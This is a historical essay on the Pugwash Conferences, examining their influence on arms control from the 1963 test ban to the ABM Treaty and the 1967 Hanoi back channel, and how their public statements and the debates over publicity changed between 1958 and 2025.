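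American officials welcomed the boxes as an addition to inspections but refused to accept them as a substitute. In February 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists at Harvard Back JFK's Policy* reported that eight professors from Harvard and MIT had publicly endorsed a plan that combined the boxes with eight inspections a year. By March, according to the Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, Washington had reduced its demand to seven, but Moscow would not accept more than three and the talks deadlocked. In August the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, so it did not need the boxes.

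Pugwash can claim a limited success here. Within about three months, an idea from one of its conferences became the Soviet leader's formal position and part of an American proposal. But the idea did not solve the problem it addressed, and the treaty succeeded by avoiding that problem. The idea returned in the late 1970s, when the Soviet government agreed in principle, during talks on a complete ban, to have special seismic stations on its soil.

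Privacy probably helped the six scientists draft the proposal. In 1962, a Soviet physicist would have taken a considerable risk by discussing the placement of foreign instruments on Soviet soil in front of reporters. But the proposal was attractive because the scientists wrote it jointly, and their joint authorship had an effect only because they made it public. Either government could accept the proposal without having to call it a concession to the other. The rule that participants spoke as individuals was therefore at least as important as privacy.

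It is also possible that the Soviet scientists were never acting independently. Given how closely the party supervised its delegations, somebody in Moscow may have approved the idea in advance to see how the West would react. Khrushchev's quick adoption of it would fit this explanation as well as the one in which the scientists persuaded him. If Moscow had approved the idea beforehand, Pugwash was still a useful place to test it, but it was adopted mainly because the Soviet government wanted it.

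### Missile defence, 1964–1972

The discussions of missile defence lasted much longer and concerned a change of mind rather than a single proposal. They began in earnest at the twelfth conference, in Udaipur, India, in January and February 1964. Two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper there arguing that neither superpower should build large defences against ballistic missiles.

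The argument against missile defences was unfamiliar to many of the Soviet participants. A defence would reduce the damage a country expected from its opponent's missiles, so the opponent would add more missiles, which was cheaper than adding enough interceptors to stop them. Both sides would spend a great deal of money without becoming safer. A defence would also be dangerous in a crisis, because a country might hope to strike first and use its interceptors against the weakened retaliation. Each side would therefore be safer if it left its own cities undefended.

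Most Soviet participants found this perverse, since they saw defence as the one plainly moral use of military technology. Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general who attended Pugwash conferences, defended anti-missile systems in a Moscow journal in October 1964. Premier Aleksei Kosygin took the same position publicly in London in February 1967, and again in June when he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin had evidently not accepted the American argument more than three years after Udaipur.

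The scientists continued to discuss missile defences at Pugwash and in the Soviet–American study group that had grown out of it. Regular participants included Mikhail Millionshchikov, who took over the Soviet Pugwash group in 1964, and the physicist Lev Artsimovitch. In June 1968 the Soviet government said it was ready to discuss limits on missile defences, and formal negotiations began in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

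Pugwash had been discussing the principle of the treaty for eight years before the governments signed it, which makes its influence plausible but doesn't prove it. Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. Their system around Moscow was expensive and of doubtful value against a large attack, and the Americans were preparing to build a more advanced one. They might have wanted a limit on defences for these reasons even if no Soviet scientist had attended the Pugwash meeting in India.

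Privacy is not the best explanation for whatever influence the scientists had, because anyone in Moscow could read the central argument against missile defence in public sources. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made it in a speech in September 1967, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published a critique of missile defence in *Scientific American* the following March. In the United States, opponents of the system fought it in congressional hearings and local protests. Evangelista points out in the Kraft and Sachse volume that Pugwash scientists worked with mass movements to promote restrictions on missile defence.

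A Soviet reader could dismiss a published article as propaganda, but he would have found it harder to dismiss Ruina, who had recently directed the Pentagon agency responsible for missile defence research and had no obvious reason to belittle his own field. The Soviet scientists could question him and his colleagues, raise the same objections at the next meeting and see whether the answers changed. Over several years this would have given them good grounds to believe that the Americans meant what they said. Trust and expertise, built up through repeated contact, explain this better than the absence of reporters, although privacy surely made it easier for a Soviet scientist to take an unwelcome argument seriously.

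Expertise alone would not have been enough either, because the experts disagreed. Evangelista notes that Bethe and Edward Teller, both senior veterans of the atomic bomb project, took opposite positions on missile defence, and that Bethe's Nobel Prize did not give him the advantage. Soviet officials had to decide whether to believe any Americans and, if so, which ones.

### The message to Hanoi, 1967

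Secrecy mattered far more in the attempt to start peace talks over Vietnam. A small Pugwash group met in Paris in June 1967, while the United States was bombing North Vietnam and the two governments were not negotiating directly. It included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the American government, and Herbert Marcovich, a French biologist who had served on the Continuing Committee. Marcovich suggested that his friend Raymond Aubrac could carry a message to Hanoi.

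Aubrac, a hero of the French Resistance, had no position in Pugwash. His connection to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, qualified him: Ho had stayed at Aubrac's house near Paris in 1946 and was godfather to his daughter. Kissinger told the State Department about the plan, and Washington let it go ahead as a private visit.

The two Frenchmen reached Hanoi in late July. Ho received Aubrac as an old friend, and the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, discussed terms with the visitors. He said North Vietnam could not negotiate while the bombing continued, but indicated that the Americans could stop it without an announcement, which would have spared them a public retreat. Kissinger passed this on to Washington.

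The American government replied in late August with an offer to stop the bombing, on the understanding that this would lead promptly to productive talks and the assumption that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the pause. Marcovich and Aubrac were to deliver the message, but American aircraft had bombed Hanoi heavily only days earlier, and North Vietnam refused to let the men return, citing the danger from the raids. They instead dealt with Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris, who accepted messages but would not meet Kissinger. North Vietnam rejected the offer as conditional, and the contact ended in October.

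None of the participants announced what they were doing, but Johnson made the substance of the offer public in a speech in San Antonio, Texas, on 29 September, while the private contact was still open. Formal talks began in Paris in May 1968, after he announced a partial halt to the bombing.

In this case secrecy was nearly indispensable. Pham Van Dong could hardly have suggested an unannounced bombing halt in a publicized meeting, and Johnson would have struggled to explain to the public why he was sending proposals through two French private citizens. But the messengers carried a text that the American government had approved, so the secrecy was that of an official back channel rather than a closed Pugwash session.

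The North Vietnamese talked to Aubrac because Ho trusted him personally. They probably would not have received a distinguished physicist who had better technical knowledge but was not Ho's friend. Pugwash contributed by putting Marcovich, who knew Aubrac, in the same room as Kissinger, who knew whom to call in Washington. Adler's switchboard metaphor describes this role very well. Pugwash was not the only possible connection, since Polish and British officials had tried to bring the two sides together during the previous year.

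The attempt began and failed because of what the governments wanted. Johnson's administration had kept its distance from Pugwash for nearly three years, but it used a Pugwash contact when one seemed likely to help. It then failed to coordinate its bombing with its diplomacy, and the messengers' discretion could not have made up for that. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* lists "track II diplomacy to end the Vietnam War" among the organisation's activities. This describes the aim fairly, but the war continued until 1975.

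### The historians' disagreement

Historians broadly agree that Pugwash kept scientists in contact when official relations were poor. They disagree about how much difference this contact made and whether that is the right question to ask.

Evangelista made a strong case for influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a study of how scientists and doctors working across borders affected Soviet policy on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces. Bernd Kubbig, a German political scientist, studied the missile defence discussions in *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996). According to Kraft and Sachse, he called Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" and described the conferences as places to exchange scientific knowledge and information. Kai-Henrik Barth, a historian of science, went further in 2006, crediting the meetings with generating ideas that shaped foreign policy decisions, especially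 on the 1963 test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If Pugwash made it possible for others to negotiate, it could have been essential to the timing of a negotiation without having much effect on its terms. The stronger claim that Pugwash shaped decisions requires evidence from inside governments.

Rubinson, who has looked for that evidence on the American side, is more cautious. He finds that Pugwash scientists had access to the president's science advisers in the late 1950s but influenced policy only intermittently. He thinks they contributed actively to the 1963 treaty but then struggled to be heard because of Johnson's hostility. His account is compatible with Evangelista's, since Pugwash could have had a lasting effect in Moscow while losing influence in Washington. That would also fit the history of the missile defence treaty, on which the Soviet position had to change more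 than the American one.

Kraft and Sachse doubt that historians can measure Pugwash's influence, since participants avoided writing down sensitive matters and governments still keep many nuclear records secret. It is also unclear what would count as influence. An American might hear an idea over dinner at a conference and repeat it to an official, who then mentions it at a meeting without remembering where it came from. Kraft and Sachse suggest looking instead at other signs of importance, such as how long Pugwash has lasted, and they value it as a place where science met politics.

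Pugwash's survival is weak evidence that it was useful. Governments may tolerate a channel because they lose nothing by it, and participants may keep coming because they enjoy the company. In his closing commentary in the Kraft and Sachse volume, Evangelista finds many of its chapters "curiously devoid" of discussion of what Pugwash achieved on war and peace. He has a point, since what mattered most to the founders was preventing a nuclear war.

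Much of the evidence for influence comes from people who had reason to believe in it. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me" in his work for a test ban under Kennedy. He was well placed to know, but he was describing events from a quarter of a century earlier in which he had played a leading part. Soviet participants had a more practical motive, since they needed to convince the party that the conferences were worth attending. One document Evangelista found in Moscow is a 1972 draft report to the Academy of Sciences on what fifteen years of Pugwash had achieved.

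Some claims of Pugwash's influence do not fit the dates. In its July 1964 newsletter, Pugwash said there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal at the United Nations to let each superpower keep a small nuclear deterrent during an intermediate stage of disarmament. The newsletter mentioned two speakers on the official disarmament talks, the British physicist Patrick Blackett at Cambridge in 1962 and the British politician Philip Noel-Baker at Dubrovnik in 1963. Noel-Baker spoke the year after the proposal, so he could not have inspired it. Blackett spoke only about a month before the Soviet foreign minister presented the plan, which left little time for an idea to pass through the Soviet bureaucracy. The newsletter also noted that ideas at Pugwash closely matched those at the official talks in Geneva, but participants who followed those talks could just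 as easily have brought the ideas to Pugwash.

Repetition can make such claims look better supported than they are. In a scholarly book, Gottstein writes that Pugwash played useful background roles in laying the groundwork for a series of treaties, and that its insights tend to reach policymakers quickly. His wording is almost identical to the description on Pugwash's website, which he cites, so the book and the website count as only one source for this judgement.

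Archival evidence is more persuasive when it shows a leader overruling his own officials. Evangelista found that the Soviet Foreign Ministry at first much preferred openly pro-communist organisations to Pugwash. Khrushchev eventually overruled the ministry because Szilard had convinced him of the value of Pugwash and of direct contacts between American and Soviet scientists. This is a clear case of a scientist changing government policy through private persuasion. But the policy concerned whether the scientists should talk, and Szilard persuaded Khrushchev through letters and a personal meeting, outside any Pugwash session.

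## What a public statement was and who spoke in it

Szilard spoke only for himself when he wrote to Khrushchev, but it is less obvious whose opinion a conference statement expresses. At various times all the participants in a Pugwash meeting adopted a text together, or one working group did, or the committee in charge wrote it for them. Sometimes a single participant signed his own account. The choice mattered because participants attended as individuals, and someone who had come to think aloud could end up sharing responsibility for a text that another person had drafted.

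### Five kinds of text

None of these texts had legal force, but a participant's reputation was at stake because colleagues, a newspaper or his own government could later hold him to the words.

| Who speaks | Example | What it commits a participant to |
|---|---|---|
| Named signatories | Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | The whole text if he signed it, otherwise nothing |
| All participants | Vienna Declaration, 1958 | The whole text, unless he is known to have abstained |
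| A working group or workshop | Consensus report on chemical warfare, April 1981 | The points his own group recorded as agreed |
| A rapporteur or other single author | Feld's account of the Geneva workshop, May 1981 | Nothing, unless he is the author |
| The Council or Executive Committee | Hiroshima Declaration, 2025 | Nothing, unless he belongs to the body that issued it |

A statement issued in the name of all participants puts more pressure on the individual than one with signatories. Someone who receives a letter asking for his signature can quietly decline, but a participant who disagrees with a statement at the end of a conference has to object in front of people he has spent the week with.

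A working group's report covers a narrower subject and represents fewer people. The Pugwash study group on chemical warfare ended every workshop by adopting a consensus report on the points where agreement seemed worth recording. In April 1981 the group reported that a treaty would need some international on-site inspection. In their personal account, Perry Robinson and Lohs could also describe a problem the group had not solved. A country might honestly declare a small, obsolete stockpile while its adversaries wrongly believed it had a large, modern one. The participants wondered whether anything short of massive inspections would convince those adversaries.

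### The Vienna Declaration

The third conference met at Kitzbühel, in the Austrian Alps, from 14 to 19 September 1958. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Third Pugwash Conference* (1958), the Continuing Committee wanted to broaden the movement considerably by inviting prominent scientists. Seventy people from twenty countries attended.

The Austrian physicist Hans Thirring had proposed his country as host and found the money. Silke Fengler writes, in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, that a foundation run by the politician Bruno Kreisky paid for the Kitzbühel meeting and the city of Vienna paid for the closing events. Kreisky and his colleagues wanted to promote Vienna as a neutral meeting place for East and West, so ending in public suited the hosts as well as the scientists.

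Russell, in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, traced the declaration to the first conference, where a committee on the social responsibilities of scientists had summarised its findings in eleven points of common belief. Fengler credits the Continuing Committee with working out the declaration, while the heading of the printed text attributes its adoption to the participants. Both could be right if the Continuing Committee prepared a draft and the conference approved it. That would also help explain how seventy people agreed on such a long document in six days.

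The declaration has seven parts:

1. **Necessity to End Wars.** Nations can destroy nuclear weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. In a major war, an industrial power could begin accumulating them again in less than a year. Mankind therefore has to eliminate all wars, including local ones, which might grow.
2. **Requirements for Ending the Arms Race.** The arms race results from distrust and adds to it. Inspectors could monitor a ban on tests fairly easily and a ban on production with more difficulty, but they would find it very hard to account for all existing weapons. Far-reaching disarmament would therefore also need political agreements and trust.
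3. **What War Would Mean.** Nuclear attacks on cities would destroy most centres of civilisation in the warring countries, and fallout would kill millions, some of them in countries that were not fighting. Limiting attacks to military targets would not prevent widespread devastation.
4. **Hazards of Bomb Tests.** Fallout from tests will claim a significant number of victims, although the genetic damage appears small compared with that from natural causes.
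5. **Science and International Cooperation.** Scientists from different countries share concepts and methods, and can help to build trust. Governments should let scientific information circulate freely, and science should be free of dogma imposed from outside.
6. **Technology in the Service of Peace.** Countries should cooperate on atomic energy, health and the industrialisation of poor countries.
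7. **The Responsibility of Scientists.** Scientists should teach the public about the dangers and the promise of science. The participants deplored the fact that science owed much of its funding to its military importance.

People from both blocs could accept this because of its wording. The participants blamed no government for the arms race. They wanted reductions in armaments, but "on an equitable basis and subject to necessary control", which combined the Soviet emphasis on disarmament with the Western emphasis on inspection. They admitted where the science was uncertain. The estimate of cancer deaths from tests depended on the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does harm. They noted that not all authorities shared this pessimistic assumption, but recommended acting on it.

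Thirring's name on the declaration shows that its wording could accommodate different views on fallout. Fengler describes newspaper articles from 1957 in which Thirring argued that fallout was no danger to health when compared with natural radiation or medical X-rays. A year later he joined in a text that predicted victims. He could point to the sentence about genetic damage, while the American chemist Linus Pauling, a campaigner against tests who also took part, could point to the one about cancer. Such agreement is real, but narrower than the number of names suggests.

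The text is dated 19 September, the last day at Kitzbühel. Russell wrote that all the members of the conference accepted it with only one abstention, but he did not name the person who abstained. The printed version lists the participants by country under the words "Adopted by the Participants" and does not mark an abstention, so a reader in 1958 could not have known that anyone had abstained. The Soviet names include Pavlichenko, the KGB's man at the conferences. Szilard's name also appears, although it was missing from the previous year's statement.

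On the morning of 20 September, the scientists presented the declaration at the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna. Austria's president, Adolf Schärf, and the press attended. In a speech, Russell recalled that his grandfather had argued for peace at a congress in the same city during the Crimean War and had been overruled. Later that day, ten of the participants addressed about 10,000 people at the Stadthalle, a large public hall, but Russell could not be there.

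He also remembered that the third conference was the first with observers, who included participants' families. But the audience of 10,000 came only after the conference had settled the text of its declaration. They could not change it, and no participant had to defend a half-formed idea in front of them. This order let Pugwash hold a large public event without opening the earlier discussions to that audience.

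On the last day the participants also adopted recommendations to the Continuing Committee. They said the most important function of such meetings was to let scientists from many nations try to understand each other and exchange views frankly, and they did not regard the declaration as their main achievement. They considered meeting as important as the subjects discussed, and asked the committee to keep the meetings unofficial, informal and preferably smaller.

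The committee nevertheless tried to win wider support for the declaration. In March 1959 Russell sent it to scientists with a questionnaire asking whether they approved of it and considered it a proper basis for future international activities. His covering letter said the committee believed the declaration already represented the views of a large number of scientists worldwide. The seventy people at Kitzbühel could not vouch for so broad a claim, which was presumably one reason for sending the questionnaire.

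### How the power to speak narrowed

In 1958 the participants had authority over the committee. Russell told the recipients of his circular that the conference in Austria had elected the committee, and the conference had also instructed it to add members. By 1981 the leadership had taken over speaking for Pugwash, and participants in most meetings no longer tried to agree on a public text.

In the July 1981 Pugwash newsletter, director-general Martin Kaplan wrote that recent meetings had avoided the "time-consuming and often sterile" task of reaching a comprehensive statement that all participants could accept. When a public statement seemed useful, the Executive Committee, or the Council at a conference, usually made it. One or two participants then wrote a personal account to give readers a rough idea of what they had discussed at the meeting.

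His complaint is easy to understand, because when everyone has to accept every sentence, the surest way to finish is to remove whatever is new. Drafting also takes time that participants could spend talking. In April 1981 the chemical warfare group spent less time on its consensus report and more on substantive discussion. The report was shorter as a result, and Perry Robinson and Lohs covered what it left out in their account.

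In May 1981 thirty people met at Rehovot, Israel, for a symposium on the future of Pugwash. They agreed on a firmer rule, that only the Council or the Executive Committee could make public statements. According to a notice on the newsletter's contents page, reports of conferences, symposia and workshops represented the views of the individuals who attended, while the Council or its Executive Committee occasionally issued official statements on behalf of Pugwash.

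The people at Rehovot also wanted Pugwash to send governments, United Nations delegations, newspapers and press agencies any reports that deserved a wider readership. Under the rule, a report could therefore be public without being official. The distinction is sensible, but journalists working to a deadline could find it hard to observe.

When a committee speaks for Pugwash, participants can attend without worrying about what they will have to endorse on the last day, which makes it easier to invite serving officials. The committee can also respond to events between conferences. A list kept by Pugwash includes Council statements on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 2005, on violence in the Middle East in July 2006 and on American nuclear bombs in Europe in June 2008. Pugwash says its large conferences take place every 18 to 24 months, but the conference after the 2017 one in Astana, Kazakhstan,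 came eight years later. If only conference participants could have spoken for Pugwash, it could not have issued any official statements in between.

A committee's opinion has the disadvantage of being less striking than an agreement among the people who were arguing. The black-box proposal of 1962 owed much of its appeal to its joint authorship. A committee with members from both blocs retains some of this advantage, but the choice of members then matters a great deal. At Rehovot, many participants thought the existing system of electing the Council by constituencies was unsuitable. They discussed it briefly and did not try to reach a conclusion.

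### The proposal by Peierls and Schaerf

The committee took over official statements, but working group reports stayed as they were. Kaplan admitted that Pugwash had not resolved the "frequently futile battle of words" over these reports at its conferences. Peierls and Schaerf, who were both at Rehovot, thought the reports were often repetitious and superficial, and the discussions more amateurish than they should have been after nearly twenty-five years.

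The signed rapporteur's account was part of their plan to give different parts of a report different authors:

| Content | Who writes it | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed points | The group, briefly | The whole group |
| Clarified disagreements | The rapporteur with people from the different sides | The people who wrote it |
| Discussion that produced neither | The rapporteur, who signs it | Normally nobody else |

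If the group had neither agreed on nor clarified anything, it could still ask the rapporteur to show a draft to one or two other people or make them co-authors. Since the paragraph would not commit anyone to a position, the group would not need to haggle over it.

Peierls and Schaerf rightly called the clarified disagreements very important. Suppose Soviet and American scientists disagree about how many inspections a treaty needs, then discover that they accept the same earthquake data and differ only about how much risk of cheating is tolerable. A government can learn from that discovery, but a report limited to common ground would omit it or reduce it to a bland sentence about the need for adequate inspection.

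Peierls and Schaerf also wanted better preparation. Each group usually had two or more conveners to keep a political balance, but none of them liked to act without consulting the others by post, so little happened before the conference. Peierls and Schaerf thought that balance mattered when running a discussion and drafting a report, but not when collecting papers beforehand. They proposed a single organizer, appointed at least a year ahead, and preferably a different person as rapporteur, because the organizer might by then have firm opinions. The rapporteur should not belong to the Council, whose business would keep him away from the discussion.

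One weakness of the plan was that the rapporteur would have to decide whether a quarrel had been clarified or merely aired, and so whether the opposing sides got a say in how he described it. He would also be answerable for what he signed. A Soviet rapporteur, for example, might have had to explain to his superiors why he had given an American argument so much space. Even so, one person writing under his own name will probably produce a more informative account than twenty people who can each delete lines.

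### The Geneva workshop of May 1981

The Geneva workshop on nuclear forces in Europe followed the new practice. Its twenty-four participants issued no joint statement. Instead, the newsletter printed a short statement by the Executive Committee, an account signed by Feld, and a background paper by the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero.

In its statement, the committee gave only its own opinion. It was seriously concerned about the deadlock over strategic weapons and the danger of a new nuclear arms race in Europe. It urged the two superpowers to resume negotiations quickly and meanwhile to unilaterally halt deployment of medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe.

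The committee also reaffirmed a conclusion from earlier workshops in the series but changed its wording. As Calogero summarised it, the April 1980 workshop had proposed that neither side should change the present *balance* of nuclear forces in Europe before or during negotiations. In December 1980 the participants had instead asked both sides not to change the present *level*, and the committee now asked them not to *increase* it. Read literally, both earlier versions would have discouraged a government from withdrawing missiles on its own, while the new one allowed this. The change was an improvement, and the full workshop might have taken hours to agree on it.

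Feld's account is several times longer and includes much that the committee left out. The participants discussed the Reagan administration's attitude to the unratified SALT II treaty on strategic weapons, and the American diplomat George Kennan's suggestion that both superpowers immediately cut their strategic forces by half. They welcomed Brezhnev's proposal to freeze new missile deployments in Europe. Feld also recorded a consensus that armaments had grown beyond any reasonable justification.

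Feld was just as willing to report disagreement. Some participants supported the popular protests against new missiles in Western Europe and expected them to succeed. Others worried that public pressure affected East and West unequally and might provoke a more hawkish reaction. Feld did not name the members of either group, and mostly wrote impersonally that things were "noted" or "mentioned". But the published list of participants included the English historian E. P. Thompson, a leader of the protest movement, so most readers could have guessed at least one of the supporters.

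The most delicate passage concerned Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging the communist government and many people feared a Soviet invasion. Feld reported the view that events there were essentially domestic and should remain so. Poland's deputy foreign minister and a man from the Soviet Central Committee were both present. Neither seems likely to have signed a statement that sounded like a warning to Moscow. Feld, an American physicist, signed the account, so neither man had to accept or disown what it said.

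Feld's account therefore contained all three kinds of material that Peierls and Schaerf distinguished a few days later, but only he signed it. A participant who felt Feld had misrepresented the argument over the protests had no agreed text to appeal to. Calogero had even more freedom in his own paper, where he argued that NATO would do well to accept Brezhnev's proposal, perhaps in a simpler form. Washington and NATO had already rejected the proposal, and the committee did not mention it.

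### Hiroshima, November 2025

Pugwash still divides the work this way. Its 63rd conference met in Hiroshima from 1 to 5 November 2025, eighty years after the atomic bombing, and Hiroshima Prefecture counted about 150 invited participants from 38 countries. In the conference programme, Pugwash (2025) labelled thirteen plenary sessions as open, far more than in Rotblat's day. The open sessions included a conversation with survivors of the bombing, a lecture on the consequences of nuclear war and panels on disarmament and disruptive technologies.

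The closed plenaries came in the middle, on 3 and 4 November, when participants discussed the Middle East, European security, Northeast Asia and Gaza without an outside audience. One panel included a former Ukrainian foreign minister and a Russian analyst, and another included a former Israeli prime minister and a former Palestinian foreign minister. Pugwash thus held most of the general discussion of nuclear weapons in open session and closed the sessions on current conflicts, where speakers have more to lose. The working groups, which the programme does not label as open or closed, met separately for seven and a half hours over three days and then reported to an open session.

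Pugwash (2025) published the names of the speakers in these closed sessions on its conference page, along with a video and the text of a speech by Iran's former foreign minister, Javad Zarif. Publishing a prepared speech does not expose the people who questioned the speaker. According to British Pugwash's *63rd Pugwash Conference in Hiroshima*, the working groups' reports are also publicly available.

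The conference ended with a press conference and a declaration. In its *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025), the Pugwash Council insisted that nobody must ever use nuclear weapons again and rejected nuclear deterrence as a source of real security. It urged states to promise not to use nuclear weapons first and called for renewed talks between the United States and Russia, whose last treaty limiting strategic weapons was about to expire. It also wanted scientists to address the destabilising risks of artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology. The Council adopted and issued the declaration itself, so the text did not need the agreement of the 150 participants.

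The next day, Tuoi Tre News' *Scientists call for abolition of nuclear weapons* (2025) left out that distinction and reported a "joint declaration" by scientists and scholars from around the globe. A participant who believes in deterrence could correct this, but few readers would see the correction. Leaving statements to the Council means participants don't have to endorse a text, but newspapers may still assume they did.

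A longer statement followed on 2 December. In it, the Pugwash Council (2025) took note of subjects that the working groups had discussed and referred readers to their reports for concrete recommendations. But it also made many recommendations of its own under the same headings, often without indicating whether a working group had proposed them. Peierls and Schaerf had wanted to keep agreed conclusions apart from everything else, but readers of this statement have to compare it with the reports to tell them apart.

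The passage on Iran shows why the choice of speaker still matters. The Council wanted Iran to eliminate its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and restore full cooperation with international inspectors, in return for relief from sanctions. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Saeed Khatibzadeh, had spoken in a closed session a month earlier. He could hardly have adopted those terms as a participant without appearing to make an offer on his government's behalf. Because the Council spoke only for itself, he could attend the conference and his government remained free to accept, reject or ignore the terms.

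## The case for speaking in public

The thirty people who met at Rehovot in May 1981 confirmed the rule that only the Council or its Executive Committee could speak for Pugwash, but they also argued about how much those bodies should say in public. Most were veterans of the conferences, and they were preparing for the meeting in Warsaw in August 1982 that would set Pugwash's policy for the next five years. They had reason to question its methods, because détente had collapsed, the Soviet Union was deploying new missiles in Europe, and NATO was about to do the same.

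Kaplan said critics called Pugwash elitist because it met in private and tried to influence governments from the inside. He thought Pugwash had often "fallen between two stools" by trying both to protect its privacy and to inform the public.

### Epstein's argument

In a paper of about a page in Pugwash's July 1981 newsletter, William Epstein, a former United Nations official who advised on disarmament, argued that Pugwash should speak publicly. He wrote that in twenty years governments had concluded eight multilateral treaties and about a dozen Soviet–American agreements, yet nuclear stockpiles kept growing and world military spending was approaching 600 billion dollars a year. He thought Pugwash had done useful work in keeping East and West in contact, but had failed, along with the United Nations and the governments, to achieve its purpose of stopping the arms race.

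Epstein thought that governments had plenty of proposals for disarmament but lacked the political will to carry them out. The members of the United Nations had adopted the most important proposals by consensus at a special session in 1978. He argued that only the pressure of public opinion could create the will to act, so Pugwash should "go public" and spread information about its work as widely as possible. For specific measures, he referred his colleagues to proposals he had made at the Munich conference in 1977, which he still considered valid.

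His paper did not call for journalists in the working sessions, so he could have accepted everything Szilard and Rotblat said about audiences and still wanted more publicity. But he did not explain why publicity for Pugwash in particular would add much to the pressure on governments.

### Ideas and political will

Klaus Gottstein doubted that governments merely lacked the will to end the arms race. Everybody wanted peace, he wrote, but the arms race went on. He did not believe that leaders were stupid or that total destruction would serve their goals. He thought they might have misunderstood the modern world, or not yet found workable ideas to replace the old ones. Countries armed because they were afraid, and their fears had psychological, ideological, historical and economic causes that no appeal would remove. Gottstein wanted Pugwash to invite arms control negotiators, senators and party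 secretaries, or their principal advisers, and work out with them in private which conditions each side could not give up.

The test-ban talks of 1963 fit either man's view. Washington and Moscow both said they wanted a complete ban and had several technical schemes to choose from, but they deadlocked over the number of inspections. Gottstein could say that they still lacked a scheme that addressed both sides' fears, while Epstein could say that governments with a real will to agree would have compromised on the number. The United Nations consensus of 1978 doesn't settle the question either, because diplomats often reach a consensus by leaving out the details they would disagree on.

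Gottstein suggested holding press conferences in many cities, long before each Pugwash conference, to announce its agenda. This would have drawn attention to the subject before any participant had said anything a reporter could quote. But he warned that people who keep hearing unwelcome facts become resigned, and eventually shut them out, unless someone also offers a realistic way forward.

Uzi Smilansky, a physicist at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, thought Pugwash should set nuclear weapons aside until it had something new to contribute, and meanwhile work on other difficult problems that fewer people were discussing. The Israeli group had proposed a workshop on the danger of conflict over oil, but the Executive Committee had considered the subject unsuitable.

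### Facts for the mass movements

Rotblat agreed with Epstein about the power of public opinion. He was convinced that Western governments would not move to limit the nuclear arms race unless the public forced them, and he welcomed the mass movements growing in Europe. Scientists could join these movements as individuals, but he could not see them leading a mass campaign, and Pugwash lacked the agreed policy that a campaign needs.

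He proposed a division of labour instead. The movements would apply the pressure, and Pugwash would do three things to make it more effective:

- keep the debate between East and West on arms limitation up to date, so that a blueprint would be ready when governments decided to negotiate;
- prepare factual material for the movements on the arms race, the consequences of nuclear war and the risks of different strategies;
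- educate its own participants, whose technical knowledge was falling behind.

Rotblat believed that this would do more to slow the arms race than direct action. His model for the factual material was a statement by a group of medical experts at the 1980 conference in Breukelen, the Netherlands, though he wanted much more thorough preparation. American scientists already had a similar division of labour. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pugwash at Thirty* (1987), the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was founded to educate and the Federation to campaign, while Pugwash handled international contacts.

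Epstein would have found the blueprint unnecessary, since he thought the plans already existed. Rotblat had the better argument here, because a government that finally gives in to its voters still needs a text that its opponent will sign, and somebody has to keep revising that text as the weapons change.

However, supplying facts is not entirely neutral. Scientists from both blocs could agree on roughly how many people a bomb would kill in a particular city, but they would find it much harder to agree on the risks of a strategy, which depend on how the opponent would react. Even the choice of which new missile to write about could help one side. Rotblat's plan therefore works best for physical and medical effects, which the public already knew something about, and less well for the disputes that divided governments.

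Rotblat also specified that public opinion moves governments in the West. Gottstein similarly wrote that it influences decision-makers "at least in some parts of the world", whereas Epstein wrote about governments in general. Soviet citizens could not march against their own government's missiles, and Western leaders complained that Moscow had less reason to negotiate if it expected Western protesters to stop NATO's missiles for it.

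The events of the next few years showed that Epstein's claim that *only* public pressure creates political will was too strong. Some participants at the Geneva workshop had predicted that public opposition would make it practically impossible for NATO to deploy its new missiles, but NATO began deploying them in late 1983 despite enormous demonstrations. Four years later the superpowers signed a treaty that abolished these missiles and their Soviet counterparts. The protests may have helped by making the missiles a political liability for Western governments, but the treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy, which no mass movement at home had forced on him.

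### Calogero and the hawks

Francesco Calogero objected to the conclusion that Pugwash should go public. He argued that it must not become an advocacy group or have a "Pugwash line", because its usefulness depended on bringing together different viewpoints. Pugwash always had to try to include "hawks", who favoured stronger armaments and a harder line, especially those with influence on decision-makers. Such people would not come to the meetings of a group that campaigned against their policies, which would leave doves to persuade each other. Calogero also worried about participants from countries where nobody could safely criticise the government in public.

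He expected the damage to build gradually. When everybody in the room agrees on an issue, it is hard to argue against taking a public stand on it. But "if we do this time and again," he wrote, "the downfall of Pugwash will follow." Each stand would presumably put off a few more people who disagreed, which would make the next stand easier to agree on.

This is a plausible account of how a forum turns into a lobby, but there is little evidence that it happened at Pugwash. Officials and a serving NATO general came to the Geneva workshop of May 1981, after Pugwash had been issuing public statements for more than twenty years. But the three participants based in the United States, Doty, Epstein and Feld, all favoured arms control, and nobody on the participant list came from the Reagan administration. American hawks had either already been driven away by the statements or never been very interested.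 Either way, Pugwash had fewer of them to lose than Calogero's argument suggests. The people at Rehovot seem to have noticed the gap, since they recommended involving experts on strategy and defence whatever their views.

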